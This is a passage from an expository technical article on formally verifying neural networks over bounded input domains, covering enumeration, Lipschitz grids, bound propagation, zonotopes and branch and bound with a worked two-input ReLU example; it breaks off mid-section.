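# Verifying neural networks on bounded input domains

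## What a verification claim says

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained neural network meets a stated condition on every input in a stated set. The program that attempts the proof is called a verifier. If the condition is false, the verifier tries to find a counterexample, an input in the set that violates it. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, place these methods in the tradition of formal verification for ordinary software, which engineers already apply to security protocols and hardware. Because the methods require a lot of computation, Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend them for safety-critical or security-critical uses. Since 2020, researchers have run a yearly competition between verifiers, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 3,373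 problems in that year's main track, on networks ranging from about a hundred parameters to an image classifier with 138 million.

A report that a network is "verified" means little until one knows which condition, and which inputs, the proof was about.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. It computes the result in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves any other sum unchanged. It is the main one in the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020). Layers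 between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In a classifier, the output layer gives one number per class, called a logit, and the network's output class is the one with the largest logit. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification starts once they are fixed.

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden ReLU neurons:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
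- h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2

In a larger worked example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang, the same two hidden neurons form the first layer, and the condition to prove is y ≤ 2.5.

The input square contains infinitely many points, so it is impossible to test them all. But each of the two ReLUs has only two modes, depending on the sign of its sum, so there are four cases to consider.

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Formula for y | Largest y in this part of the square |
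|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2·x1 | 2, along the edge x1 = 1 |
| positive | zero or negative | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| zero or negative | positive | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| zero or negative | zero or negative | 0 | 0 |

The rows cover every point of the square, so the true maximum of y is 2, and the bound y ≤ 2.5 holds with a margin of 0.5.

The argument works because the network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space splits into finitely many regions and the output is a linear formula on each one. A linear formula on a polygon reaches its maximum at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to find the maximum over the whole polygon. Any network built from weighted sums and ReLUs has this form. So do networks that take the larger of two values, because max(a, b) equals ReLU(a − b) + b, as Liu and colleagues point out.

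### The four parts of a claim

Written out, a verification claim has the form

for all x in D, P(f(x)).

Here f is the network, D is the input domain (the exact set of inputs the claim covers), and P is the property, a condition on the output. The formula does not specify the arithmetic used to evaluate f. In the small example, f is the network above, D is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], P is y ≤ 2.5, and f is evaluated in exact real arithmetic. If the network, domain, property or arithmetic changes, the proof no longer applies as it stands.

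**The network** means one particular set of weights. Verifiers usually read it from a file in ONNX, a standard format for trained models, and read the rest of the claim from a separate query in a language called VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defends this separation by arguing that it lets verifiers check the same file that engineers deploy. The query specifies nothing about the network except the shape of its inputs and outputs, so anyone can pair it with a different model of the same shape. Doing so makes a new claim, which needs its own proof.

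**The input domain** may be a finite list, in which case a program can sometimes run the network on every entry. More often it is a continuous region. The standard case is a small box around one known input x0, such as a photograph, in which each pixel may change by at most ε, and the claim covers only inputs inside that box.

**The property** can be a safety limit on a controller's output, as with y ≤ 2.5. For classifiers it is usually local robustness, meaning that the answer stays the same throughout the box. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, express this through a margin. If c is the correct class and f_i(x) is the logit of class i, let

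h(x) = the smallest value of f_c(x) − f_i(x) over all classes i other than c.

The network is locally robust at x0 if h(x) > 0 for every x in the box. Other properties involve two runs. Monotonicity, for instance, requires that raising a certain input never lowers the output, so the claim covers pairs of inputs to the same network. Roy and colleagues added constructs to VNN-LIB for such cases and for comparing a network with a retrained copy of itself.

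**The arithmetic** matters because computers run networks in finite-precision numbers, which round at each step, while many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, so the same weights define slightly different functions. VNN-LIB 2.0 requires the author of a query to name a number type. Choosing "real" amounts to explicitly allowing the verifier to ignore rounding and acknowledging that the result may be wrong for the network as it actually runs.

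### Searching for an input that breaks the property

Most verifiers check a claim by searching for a counterexample. "P holds for all x in D" is false exactly when P fails for some x in D, so the verifier negates P and looks for an input in D that satisfies the negation. For the small network, it checks whether any x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 give y > 2.5. If no such pair exists, the original claim is true. The competition calls this result "unsat", because the counterexample conditions are unsatisfiable, and uses "sat" when a counterexample exists.

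For robustness, the opposite of "class c beats every other class" is "at least one other class ties with c or beats it", so the query becomes a list of alternatives, and an input that satisfies any of them is a counterexample. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) criticize the first version of VNN-LIB for leaving this reversal to the person writing the query. The reversal is easy to get wrong. Suppose a user wants to prove that y ≤ 2 for the small network, which is true, but writes the opposite as y ≥ 2 instead of y > 2. The verifier will correctly return (1, 0), where y = 2, and the user will conclude that a true property is false.

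There are three possible verdicts.

- *Proven*: no input in the domain breaks the property.
- *Refuted*: the verifier has a counterexample.
- *Unknown*: the verifier stopped without either.

A refutation is easy to check by running the network on the counterexample and looking at the output. For y ≤ 1.9, the point (1, 0) is a counterexample, and checking it takes one line of addition. A proof can't be checked this way, because no single input can confirm it. The rules of VNN-COMP reflect this difference: when two verifiers disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers then run. A correct verdict of either kind earns 10 points, an unknown earns nothing, and a wrong one loses 150.

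A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a property as proven when the property is false. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always reaches a proof or a genuine counterexample. Neither guarantee is worth much alone. A program that printed "unknown" for every problem would be sound. The survey by Liu and colleagues defines completeness as never returning "unknown" and never reporting a violation that doesn't exist, so a program that printed "proven" every time would be complete by that definition.

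Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete, because they replace the network's exact behaviour with a simpler approximation that is certain to contain it. A verifier of the small network that used only the fact that neither hidden neuron can exceed 2 would conclude that y ≤ 4. That bound is correct, but it neither proves nor refutes y ≤ 2.5, so the verifier would have to answer "unknown". A complete method can also run out of time. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, gave 1,982 correct proofs and 1,182 correct refutations in the main track, but did not correctly settle about 200 of the 3,373 problems within the time limit. For those problems, "unknown" is not evidence that the property holds or that it fails.

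### Evidence that falls short of proof

Ordinary testing runs the network on a sample of inputs, so it can miss violations, even on the square. The property y ≤ 1.99 is false there, but it fails only on a thin strip near the edge x1 = 1, which covers about 0.25% of the area. A hundred random test points would all miss the strip nearly 80% of the time.

Random sampling can also miss errors in high dimensions, even with millions of points. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. They tested it on 20 million random points and saw no errors. They then moved points along the sphere in whichever direction increased the network's error, and found misclassified points. The average distance from a random point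 on the inner sphere to the nearest error they could find was only 0.18, whereas the closest two among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

A search of this kind is an adversarial attack, and it finds many errors that sampling misses. A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is safe, though, because the attack follows the local slope and can get stuck. Zhou and colleagues built networks to exploit this weakness. They picked a random point inside the permitted box around an input and trained the network to misclassify that point by a small margin, while also training it to resist attacks everywhere else. They then discarded every case in which a stronger attack could still find the planted error, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In each of these cases, the robustness property is false but the standard attack finds no counterexample.

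A statistical guarantee bounds how often errors occur when inputs are drawn from a particular distribution. For example, zero errors in 20 million independent draws supports the statement, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1.5 in 10 million. That statement is valid, but it does not establish that no errors exist, which is what a verification claim asserts.

Gilmer and colleagues give an unusually clear example of the gap between a low error rate and no errors. They trained a simpler network, with squaring in place of ReLU, whose decision depends on 500 coefficients. It can be shown algebraically that the network makes no errors if and only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million examples, the network again made no mistakes on 20 million random points, and its estimated error rate was at most around one in a hundred billion.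 But more than half of its coefficients were outside the range, so it does misclassify some inputs. That error rate may be enough for an application whose inputs arrive at random, but it offers little assurance where someone is choosing inputs to cause a failure.

Some verifiers also return statistical results rather than proofs. One entrant in the 2026 competition, NNV, includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Another, SobolBox, samples the domain, optimizes towards the most extreme outputs it can find, and returns "unsat" if these stay within the limit. Its developer describes such verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition reports both kinds of result as "unsat", the same word it uses for a proof, so a reader has to know which method produced the result.

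### The whole network or one component

So far, f has been the complete network, but it can also be part of one. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a query can name values inside the network and place conditions on them. Researchers who study how networks work internally often isolate a circuit, a subset of components that they think produces a given behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) treats a circuit as a function by holding all the other components at fixed values. A verifier can then prove properties of that function, but those properties may not hold for the complete network.

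In the small example, we can isolate the component h1 by setting h2 to zero, which is called ablation. If we restrict the domain to points where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, it follows immediately that the component's output is always zero. The full network does not have this property, because at (1, −1) h2 and y are both 2.

Conversely, a counterexample for one component may be impossible in the full network. If we consider only the last step, y = h1 + h2, and allow h1 and h2 each to range from 0 to 2, then y ≤ 2.5 is false, because h1 = h2 = 2 gives y = 4. But the network can produce those two values only if x1 = 2, which is outside the square.

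Applying a component's result to the whole network therefore requires a further claim, with its own domain and its own proof. Hadad and colleagues claim that the circuit's output and the full network's output differ by at most δ for every input in the domain. To check this, they join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input and run a verifier on it. If h1 stands in for the small network, the two outputs differ by h2, and the smallest provable δ on the full square is 2, which is as large as the network's largest output.

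## The input domain and when every input can be checked

The most direct way to prove a property is to run the network on every input in the domain and check each output. This method is sound and complete, and it works for any network that a computer can run, as long as the domain is finite and small enough to test every input.

Some domains are finite lists, such as a fixed set of prompts for a language model. Others become finite when their values are rounded, which is called quantization. If each input can take only certain values, the domain is a grid of every combination of those values.

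Other domains are continuous, such as the small box around one photograph. Researchers also call this box a ball, because it contains every input within a distance ε of the photograph, where distance is the largest change in any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ distance). In control systems the inputs are often a few physical quantities, such as speed and distance, so a box in the space of these quantities (the state space) can cover a wide range of situations. The largest box is the whole state space, meaning every state the designers allow for.

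### Counting the inputs

A network with d inputs of k bits each has 2^(kd) possible input combinations. Each additional 8-bit input multiplies that number by 256.

In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) used one processor core to run a network with seven hidden layers of 100 neurons each on 860,672 inputs in 0.866 seconds. This gives a realistic speed of about a million inputs per second.

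| Domain | Number of inputs | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 8 bits each | 2^16 = 65,536 | 0.07 seconds |
| Five inputs, 8 bits each | 2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 | 13 days |
| Prompts of three tokens, vocabulary of 50,257 | 50,257^3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^14 | 4 years |
| Two inputs, 32 bits each | 2^64 ≈ 1.8 × 10^19 | 580,000 years |
| Image of 784 pixels, 8 bits each | 2^6272 ≈ 10^1888 | more than 10^1874 years |

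The first row is the small network from the previous section with its two inputs rounded to 8 bits. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the same network already has too many possible inputs to check. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. Four years is an underestimate for the token row, because a language model does far more arithmetic per input than Jia and Rinard's network.

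Enumeration is easy to divide among machines. A thousand cores would finish the five-input case in about 18 minutes but would need more than two years for seven inputs. No amount of hardware would make enumeration feasible for the image. Even if every pixel were either black or white, there would be 2^784, or about 10^236, possible images.

The relevant d is the number of inputs that vary within the domain, which may be much smaller than the number the network takes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft components from 400 to 800 measurements. Its robustness queries allow only 2 to 16 of these measurements to change. At 8 bits each, two measurements give 65,536 cases, which are easy to check exhaustively, but sixteen give about 3 × 10^38, which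 is far too many to check.

When every input can be checked, a solver's proof may add little. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, trained a language model of about 8,000 parameters on two tasks with 128 possible inputs each. In one, the model had to choose the closing quotation mark that matched the opening one. Somani acknowledges that running all 128 inputs is enough to show that a circuit from this model gives the right answers. A solver's proof of the same fact mainly checks that the researcher extracted and encoded the circuit correctly. A solver is needed, however, to prove that the answer stays the same under every small change to the model's internal values, because those values vary continuously.

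### When a grid covers the points in between

Checking a network on a grid of inputs proves nothing about the inputs between the grid points unless there is a limit on how fast the output can change. A Lipschitz constant L is such a limit, since moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L × r.

The small network has Lipschitz constant 2. On each part of the square, its output y is given by one of four formulas: 2·x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 0. If each input changes by at most r, the value of each formula changes by at most 2r. The output has no jumps where the parts meet, so the same bound holds when the inputs move from one part to another.

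Now take 256 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1 for each input. Neighbouring values are 2/255 apart, so every point in the square is within 1/255 of a grid point in ℓ∞ distance. The largest y on the grid is 2. Therefore, everywhere in the square,

y ≤ 2 + 2 × 1/255 ≈ 2.008.

The maximum over the domain is at most the maximum over the grid plus L × r, where L is the Lipschitz constant and r is the greatest distance from any point in the domain to its nearest grid point. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) uses the same reasoning, with the worst case halfway between two neighbouring grid points. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) proves that a grid search finds a network's lowest output to within a stated error if the network has a known Lipschitz constant.

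The grid can be coarse if the property holds by a wide margin. To prove y ≤ 2.5, r may be as large as 0.25, so five values per input are enough and the proof takes 25 runs of the network. Proving y ≤ 2.001 the same way takes 2,001 values per input, or about four million runs. With five inputs and the same Lipschitz constant, the two counts become 3,125 and about 3 × 10^16. The number of runs therefore grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as it does in enumeration, but the number of values per input depends on the margin and L instead of the number of bits.

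Any valid L gives a correct proof, but doubling L roughly doubles the number of grid values needed per input. Finding the smallest valid L is NP-hard, as *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes, so in practice people use an upper estimate. A simple method is to bound the constant of each layer separately and multiply the bounds. In the small network, each hidden neuron changes by at most 2 per unit of input distance, and the output changes by at most 2 per unit of change in the hidden neurons. The product is 4, twice the smallest valid L. In a deep network, such overestimates multiply from layer to layer.

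Researchers use grid proofs to verify controllers, which have few inputs. They train a second network as a certificate, a function of the system's state that proves the controller safe if it satisfies certain inequalities at every state. They then check the inequalities at grid points, making them stricter by an allowance for the states in between. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) subtracts this allowance before taking an exponential instead of afterwards, which lets it use a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension in its worked example. For a system with three state variables, that would mean over 200,000 times fewer points.

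### Rounding the inputs

Jia and Rinard avoid the problem of points between grid points by putting a rounding step q in front of the network, so that the system computes f(q(x)) instead of f(x). Every input then produces the same output as the grid point it rounds to. To verify a property over a region, one runs the network on every grid point that inputs in the region round to.

In the small example, suppose q rounds both inputs to the nearest of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Running the network on the 25 grid points then proves y ≤ 2 for every input and needs no Lipschitz constant. Without the rounding step, the same 25 runs prove only y ≤ 2.5.

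Jia and Rinard tested the method on networks modelled on those of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Rounding suits this application because the networks compress a lookup table that already has a grid. Each network takes five inputs, for which the table has 32 values for the distance to the other aircraft, 41 for its direction, 41 for its heading and 4 for each aircraft's speed, giving 860,672 combinations. The original training data was not public for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard generated a similar table with modified open-source software and trained their own networks on it.

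They compared enumeration with ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network over the continuous region. They checked that the network advises a strong left turn when another aircraft is in a certain nearby position, a property on which many verifiers take the longest. Enumeration used one processor core, while ReluVal used several.

| Method | 5 hidden layers of 50 neurons | 7 hidden layers of 100 neurons |
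|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Enumeration, 60 grid points for this property | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Enumeration, all 860,672 grid points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

Jia and Rinard claim a speedup of tens of thousands of times. This is correct for the larger network when enumeration covers only the 60 points. For the smaller network, the speedup is about 300 times, and enumerating the whole grid takes more than half as long as running ReluVal. But a single pass over the whole grid is enough to check any number of properties.

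The count of 60 also seems too low. It includes only the grid points inside the property's region, but Jia and Rinard's definition requires every grid point that some input in the region rounds to. The region includes directions down to −0.4 radians. Grid directions are about 0.157 radians apart, so −0.4 rounds to −0.471, which is outside the region and missing from the 60. Checking the whole grid would include the missing points and still take less than a second.

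More importantly, ReluVal proves a property of the original network f, whereas enumeration proves a property of f(q(x)), where q rounds the input. If engineers deploy the network without the rounding step, the enumeration proof covers only the grid points.

Adding the rounding step changes the system's behaviour between grid points, where its output now jumps from one value to the next. Jia and Rinard argue that this is acceptable for collision avoidance, because looking up the nearest table entry gave effective advice in earlier simulations. Their smaller network chose the same action as the table for 96.87% of entries, and their larger network did so for 98.54%. The rounding step added about 2% to the running time.

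Enumeration also accounts for rounding errors in the network's own arithmetic, which many verifiers ignore. Running the network on the aircraft's hardware and software produces exactly the outputs that the aircraft will use. Jia and Rinard ran the network on a workstation, so a real certification would have to repeat the runs on the aircraft's system.

### The regions that verifiers work on

Most published verification results are about continuous regions that are too large to enumerate. Kaulen and colleagues list the regions used in the 2025 competition, and the 2026 competition kept the ones below.

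| Benchmark | Task | Inputs that vary | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | None (synthetic networks) | 2 | The square from −2 to 2 |
| cersyve | Certifying controllers as safe | 2 to 6 | The whole bounded state space |
| LinearizeNN | Steering an aircraft along a taxiway | 4 | Ranges for position, heading and two scene variables |
| safeNLP | Recognizing certain kinds of question | 30 | A box around variants of one sentence |
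| ViT | Classifying small photographs | 3,072 | Each value within 1/255 of the original |
| MetaRoom | Recognizing indoor objects | 5,376 | Pixel ranges for a tiny camera movement |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying photographs | 1 to 150,528 | Changes to selected pixels of one image |

Regions with few input variables tend to be wide. In cersyve, the verifier must show that the certificate is valid for every state within the system's bounds. This means that no state marked safe breaks the safety constraint, and that the system never moves from a state marked safe to one that isn't marked safe. According to the benchmark's proposal, most other benchmarks cover only small regions around data points or part of the state space.

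When a network has thousands of inputs, the regions checked are narrow. An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so a change of 1/255 is a single level. Ladner and colleagues report a 2026 benchmark with limits on this change ranging from 1/255 to 8/255, using networks trained to be easier to certify.

MetaRoom is meant to represent a slight movement of a robot's camera. The camera shifts by up to 10^-5 metres (0.01 mm) or turns by up to 2.5 × 10^-4 degrees. The benchmark computes each pixel's lowest and highest value during the movement and gives the verifier a box made of those ranges.

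The box contains many images that no camera position produces. For example, one pixel can take its value from the start of the movement while its neighbour takes its value from the end. If the pixel ranges are correct, a proof for the box covers every camera position in the movement. A counterexample, however, may be an image the camera could never record.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) describes a tighter region for changes of this kind. Its method bounds each pixel's value by linear functions of the transformation's parameters, such as the angle of rotation, so the pixels can no longer vary independently. It fits these functions at a sample of transformations, then uses a Lipschitz constant to shift them until they hold for all the transformations in between. This step applies the grid argument to the input region instead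 of the network's output.

LinearizeNN reduces the number of inputs by putting an image generator in front of the controller. The generator takes four numbers (the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two variables that represent differences in the scene) and produces a camera image. At 8 bits each, they have about 4.3 billion combinations, few enough to enumerate. But the proof covers only images that the generator can make, and a real camera may record others.

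### Boxes around sentences

Text is harder to describe with a box, because small edits to a sentence don't correspond to small changes in numbers. The safeNLP benchmark therefore uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A small classifier with 128 hidden neurons then decides from the embedding, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot.

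For each sentence of the relevant class, the benchmark generates variants with typing errors, changed words and complete rephrasings. It computes the embeddings of all the variants and the smallest box that contains them. The verifier must show that the classifier gives the right answer at every point in the box.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, examine what such a proof means for actual sentences. Sentences form a discrete set, so most points in the box are not the embedding of any sentence. The box can also include points far from the variants it is built around. If two variants had the embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), the smallest box would be the full square, including the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0). A box in 30 dimensions has over a billion corners. The smallest convex shape around the variants would fit more closely, but Casadio and colleagues consider it too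 computationally demanding in high dimensions, so they rotate the box to improve the fit.

A box can also miss sentences it should contain. If a user phrases the question in a way that resembles none of the generated variants, its embedding may fall outside the box. Casadio and colleagues found that smaller balls around single sentences are easier to verify but contain fewer new phrasings. Boxes around generated variants did better in both respects because their size and shape suited the task.

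A third problem is that the box may contain sentences that should be classified differently from the original. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase a message in which a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. It produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about being human. If the embedding of this sentence falls in the box, a proof that the classifier gives the whole box the original label guarantees that it will misclassify the sentence.

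A smaller box is less likely to include wrong sentences but more likely to miss right ones. For some purposes, checking a finite list of sentences directly would be simpler. If each word of a ten-word question has five possible replacements, there are 6^10, or about 60 million, versions to run. Running them all would check the embedding model as well as the classifier, but it would not cover any phrasing outside the list.

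### How much a small domain proves

One objection to many of these results is that the domain is too small to matter. A 1/255 box around a photograph in the ViT benchmark contains up to 3^3072, or about 10^1466, 8-bit images. That is far too many to enumerate, but only about one in 10^5932 of all images of that size. A proof about the box therefore provides very little information about how the network will behave on the next photograph it is given.

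A result verified on a bounded domain applies only to inputs in that domain. Somani's largest result, for example, covers a list of 1,280 prompts and has a known counterexample outside that list. Somani writes that "the domain is part of the claim", which is the usual reply to the charge of overclaiming, and a good one. How useful the result is still depends on whether the deployed system will receive inputs from the domain.

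Engineers can sometimes ensure that the checked domain contains every input the network will process. Jia and Rinard's method rounds every input to a grid point before it reaches the network, so checking all the grid points is enough. Engineers can similarly program a controller not to act on readings outside the range covered by the proof.

Small domains can also be combined, since a property that holds on each of two domains holds on both together. MetaRoom's camera interval is only 2 × 10^-5 metres wide, but 500 such intervals would cover a centimetre of movement in one direction. Running 500 proofs is realistic, though all of them must succeed. The same approach fails for images because there are too many boxes to check. A 1/255 box spans 3 of the 256 levels of each value, so covering every possible 8-bit ViT input would take 86^3072, or about 10^5943, boxes. It also isn't clear what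 one would prove about all these inputs, because most of them look like noise and have no correct label.

The objection is stronger where researchers chose the size of the region to suit the verifiers. In a benchmark on electrical power networks, the proposers adjusted the permitted change in demand according to whether a simple attack could easily find a violation. This makes the benchmark a good test of verifiers, but the region may not match the changes in demand that a grid operator has to handle.

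For image classifiers, local proofs can provide only a statistical estimate about new inputs. Ladner and colleagues report a network for which a verifier proved the correct answer within 2/255 for 66% of 10,000 test images. If future photographs come from the same source, roughly two thirds of them should have the same guarantee, but a verifier must check each one to determine which do. The ViT benchmark cannot be used to make this estimate because its proposers removed the images on which an attack succeeded and those that a simple method could already verify.

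## How a continuous region is covered by bounds and case splits

To prove a property over a continuous region, a verifier computes limits that the output cannot exceed anywhere in the region. If the limits are too loose to settle the property, the verifier divides the problem into cases and computes new limits for each one.

The small network from earlier illustrates how much each kind of bound can prove. It computes h1 = max(0, x1 + x2), h2 = max(0, x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2, with x1 and x2 each between −1 and 1. The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5.

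### Intervals and sloping lines

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, works forward through the network and computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is too loose to prove the property. h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1), but the intervals don't record which inputs produce which values.

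Linear bounds keep that information by bounding each neuron's output with linear formulas in the network's inputs. Let z be the input to a ReLU, and let l and u be the lowest and highest values of z in the region. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns z unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0, so a linear formula describes the neuron exactly in both cases. If l is negative and u is positive, the bend in the ReLU falls inside the region, and the neuron is called unstable.

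For an unstable neuron, the verifier uses a relaxation, a simpler description that is certain to contain the neuron's true behaviour. The straight line joining the ends of the ReLU's graph at l and u never falls below the graph, so

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, which makes the line (z + 2)/2. Therefore

- h1 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2
- h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2
- y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

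The x2 terms cancel, which lowers the limit from 4 to 3. The remaining error comes from the gap between the line and the ReLU. At (1, 0), for example, each hidden neuron equals 1 but its line gives 1.5.

Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 can serve as a lower bound, because it stays on or below the ReLU. In the small network, these lines give y ≥ 2α·x1. Over the whole square, the best slope is 0, which gives y ≥ 0. If x1 is at least 0.5, the best slope is 1, which gives y ≥ 1. Each bound equals the true minimum of y over its region.

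CROWN extends this calculation to deep networks. It starts from the output and works backwards, replacing each unstable ReLU with one of its lines, until it has a linear function of the inputs. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line where a ReLU has a positive weight and the lower line where the weight is negative. The maximum of the resulting linear function a·x + c over a box with centre x̂ and half-widths ε is a·x̂ + |a|·ε + c. CROWN also needs l and u for every hidden neuron, which it can find by treating each neuron in turn as the output.

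A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the lower slopes to tighten the final bound. Since every slope from 0 to 1 gives a correct bound, the adjustment can stop at any point and the proof will still be sound.

Another method is to keep all three inequalities for each unstable neuron (h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line) and pass them to a linear programming solver, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear formula under linear constraints. The three inequalities form a triangle around the ReLU's graph. For the small network, this again gives y ≤ 3. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proved that bound propagation with the best slopes gives the same result as the linear program if both start from the same l and u for the hidden neurons. But bound propagation is much faster because it runs well on graphics processors (GPUs).

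### Zonotopes and star sets

Other verifiers push a geometric set of possible values, such as a zonotope, forward through the network. A zonotope is the set of points reached from a centre by adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by any factor between −1 and 1. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes zonotopes as stretched and shifted copies of a cube, which makes them symmetric. Weighted sums turn a zonotope into another zonotope exactly, but an unstable ReLU does not.

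In the small network, let x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, where e1 and e2 are free factors. Each ReLU lies between the parallel lines z/2 and z/2 + 1, and a new factor can represent the position between them:

- h1 = (e1 + e2)/2 + 1/2 + e3/2
- h2 = (e1 − e2)/2 + 1/2 + e4/2
- y = 1 + e1 + e3/2 + e4/2.

The output therefore lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit is the same as with lines, but the lower limit is worse than the 0 that intervals give, because this zonotope needs two parallel lines.

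A star set avoids this restriction by letting the free factors obey any set of linear inequalities. It can represent the whole triangle around each ReLU, which gives a range of 0 to 3 for y. A verifier can also avoid approximation by splitting the star set wherever a ReLU bends. In the small network, this produces at most four star sets, one for each combination of signs, which give the exact range of 0 to 2.

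According to the tool descriptions collected by Kaulen and colleagues, the verifiers CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, while nnenum and NNV use star sets. NNV's exact mode can also construct the complete set of inputs that violate a property, and an engineer can learn more from this set than from a single counterexample.

### Branch and bound

None of these approximate bounds proves y ≤ 2.5 on the whole square. Branch and bound improves them by splitting the region into smaller problems. For a property y ≤ c on a domain D, the procedure is:

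```
function verify(D, c):
    problems = [D]
    while problems is not empty:
        S = remove one problem from problems
        if S contains no inputs:
            continue
        if upper_bound(y, S) <= c:
            continue                      # proven on S
        x = choose an input in S
        if y(x) > c:
            return "refuted", x
        S1, S2 = split(S)
        add S1 and S2 to problems
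    return "proven"
```

The procedure is sound if the two parts S1 and S2 together cover S and every upper bound is correct. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) showed that several earlier verifiers are special cases of this procedure, and that it handles any property made of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Extra layers at the end of the network can combine the inequalities into one number whose sign determines whether the property holds. For local robustness, that number is the margin defined earlier.

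One way to split the region is to cut the range of an input. Here is a run on the small network that uses the linear bounds and halves the range of x1 at each split.

| Range of x1 | Upper bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 3 | Split at 0 |
| −1 to 0 | 4/3 | Proven |
| 0 to 1 | 8/3 | Split at 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.8 | Proven |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.4 | Proven |

The bounds improve because each neuron has a narrower range over a smaller region, so the line bounding it fits more closely. In the last row, z runs from −0.5 to 2 for both neurons, so the line is 0.8(z + 0.5). Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 0.8(2·x1 + 1) ≤ 2.4.

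The choice of input matters. Cutting x2 at 0 leaves an upper bound of 8/3 on both halves, so neither is proven. The linear bound y ≤ x1 + 2 indicates in advance that x1 is the better input to cut, because the bound does not depend on x2. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, describes a "smart branching" option that uses the linear bound to choose which input to cut. The tutorial recommends this option over naive branching but notes that it does not always help.

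The other way is to split on an unstable neuron, with one case where its input is positive (the neuron is on) and one where it is negative (the neuron is off). The relaxation of that neuron then disappears, because the ReLU is linear in each case. The small network needs two such splits:

- If h1 is off, y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 ≤ 2.
- If h1 is on, the bound on y is still 3, so the verifier splits on h2 as well.
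- If h1 and h2 are both on, y = 2·x1 ≤ 2.
- If h1 is on and h2 is off, y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.

Both runs compute five bounds and end with three cases, but only the neuron splits bring the bound down to the true maximum of 2.

### Making use of the case conditions

When a verifier splits on a neuron, each case restricts the inputs. For example, if h1 is on, then x1 + x2 ≥ 0. Ordinary CROWN can't use this condition when it computes the final bound, because that bound covers the whole input box, including points outside the case.

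The property y ≥ −0.5 is true because neither neuron's output can be negative. When both neurons are on, CROWN simplifies y to 2·x1 and computes a minimum of −2, at x1 = −1. But no input with x1 = −1 belongs to this case, since x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 together imply x1 ≥ 0. The verifier has already split both neurons, so it can't correct the bound by splitting more neurons.

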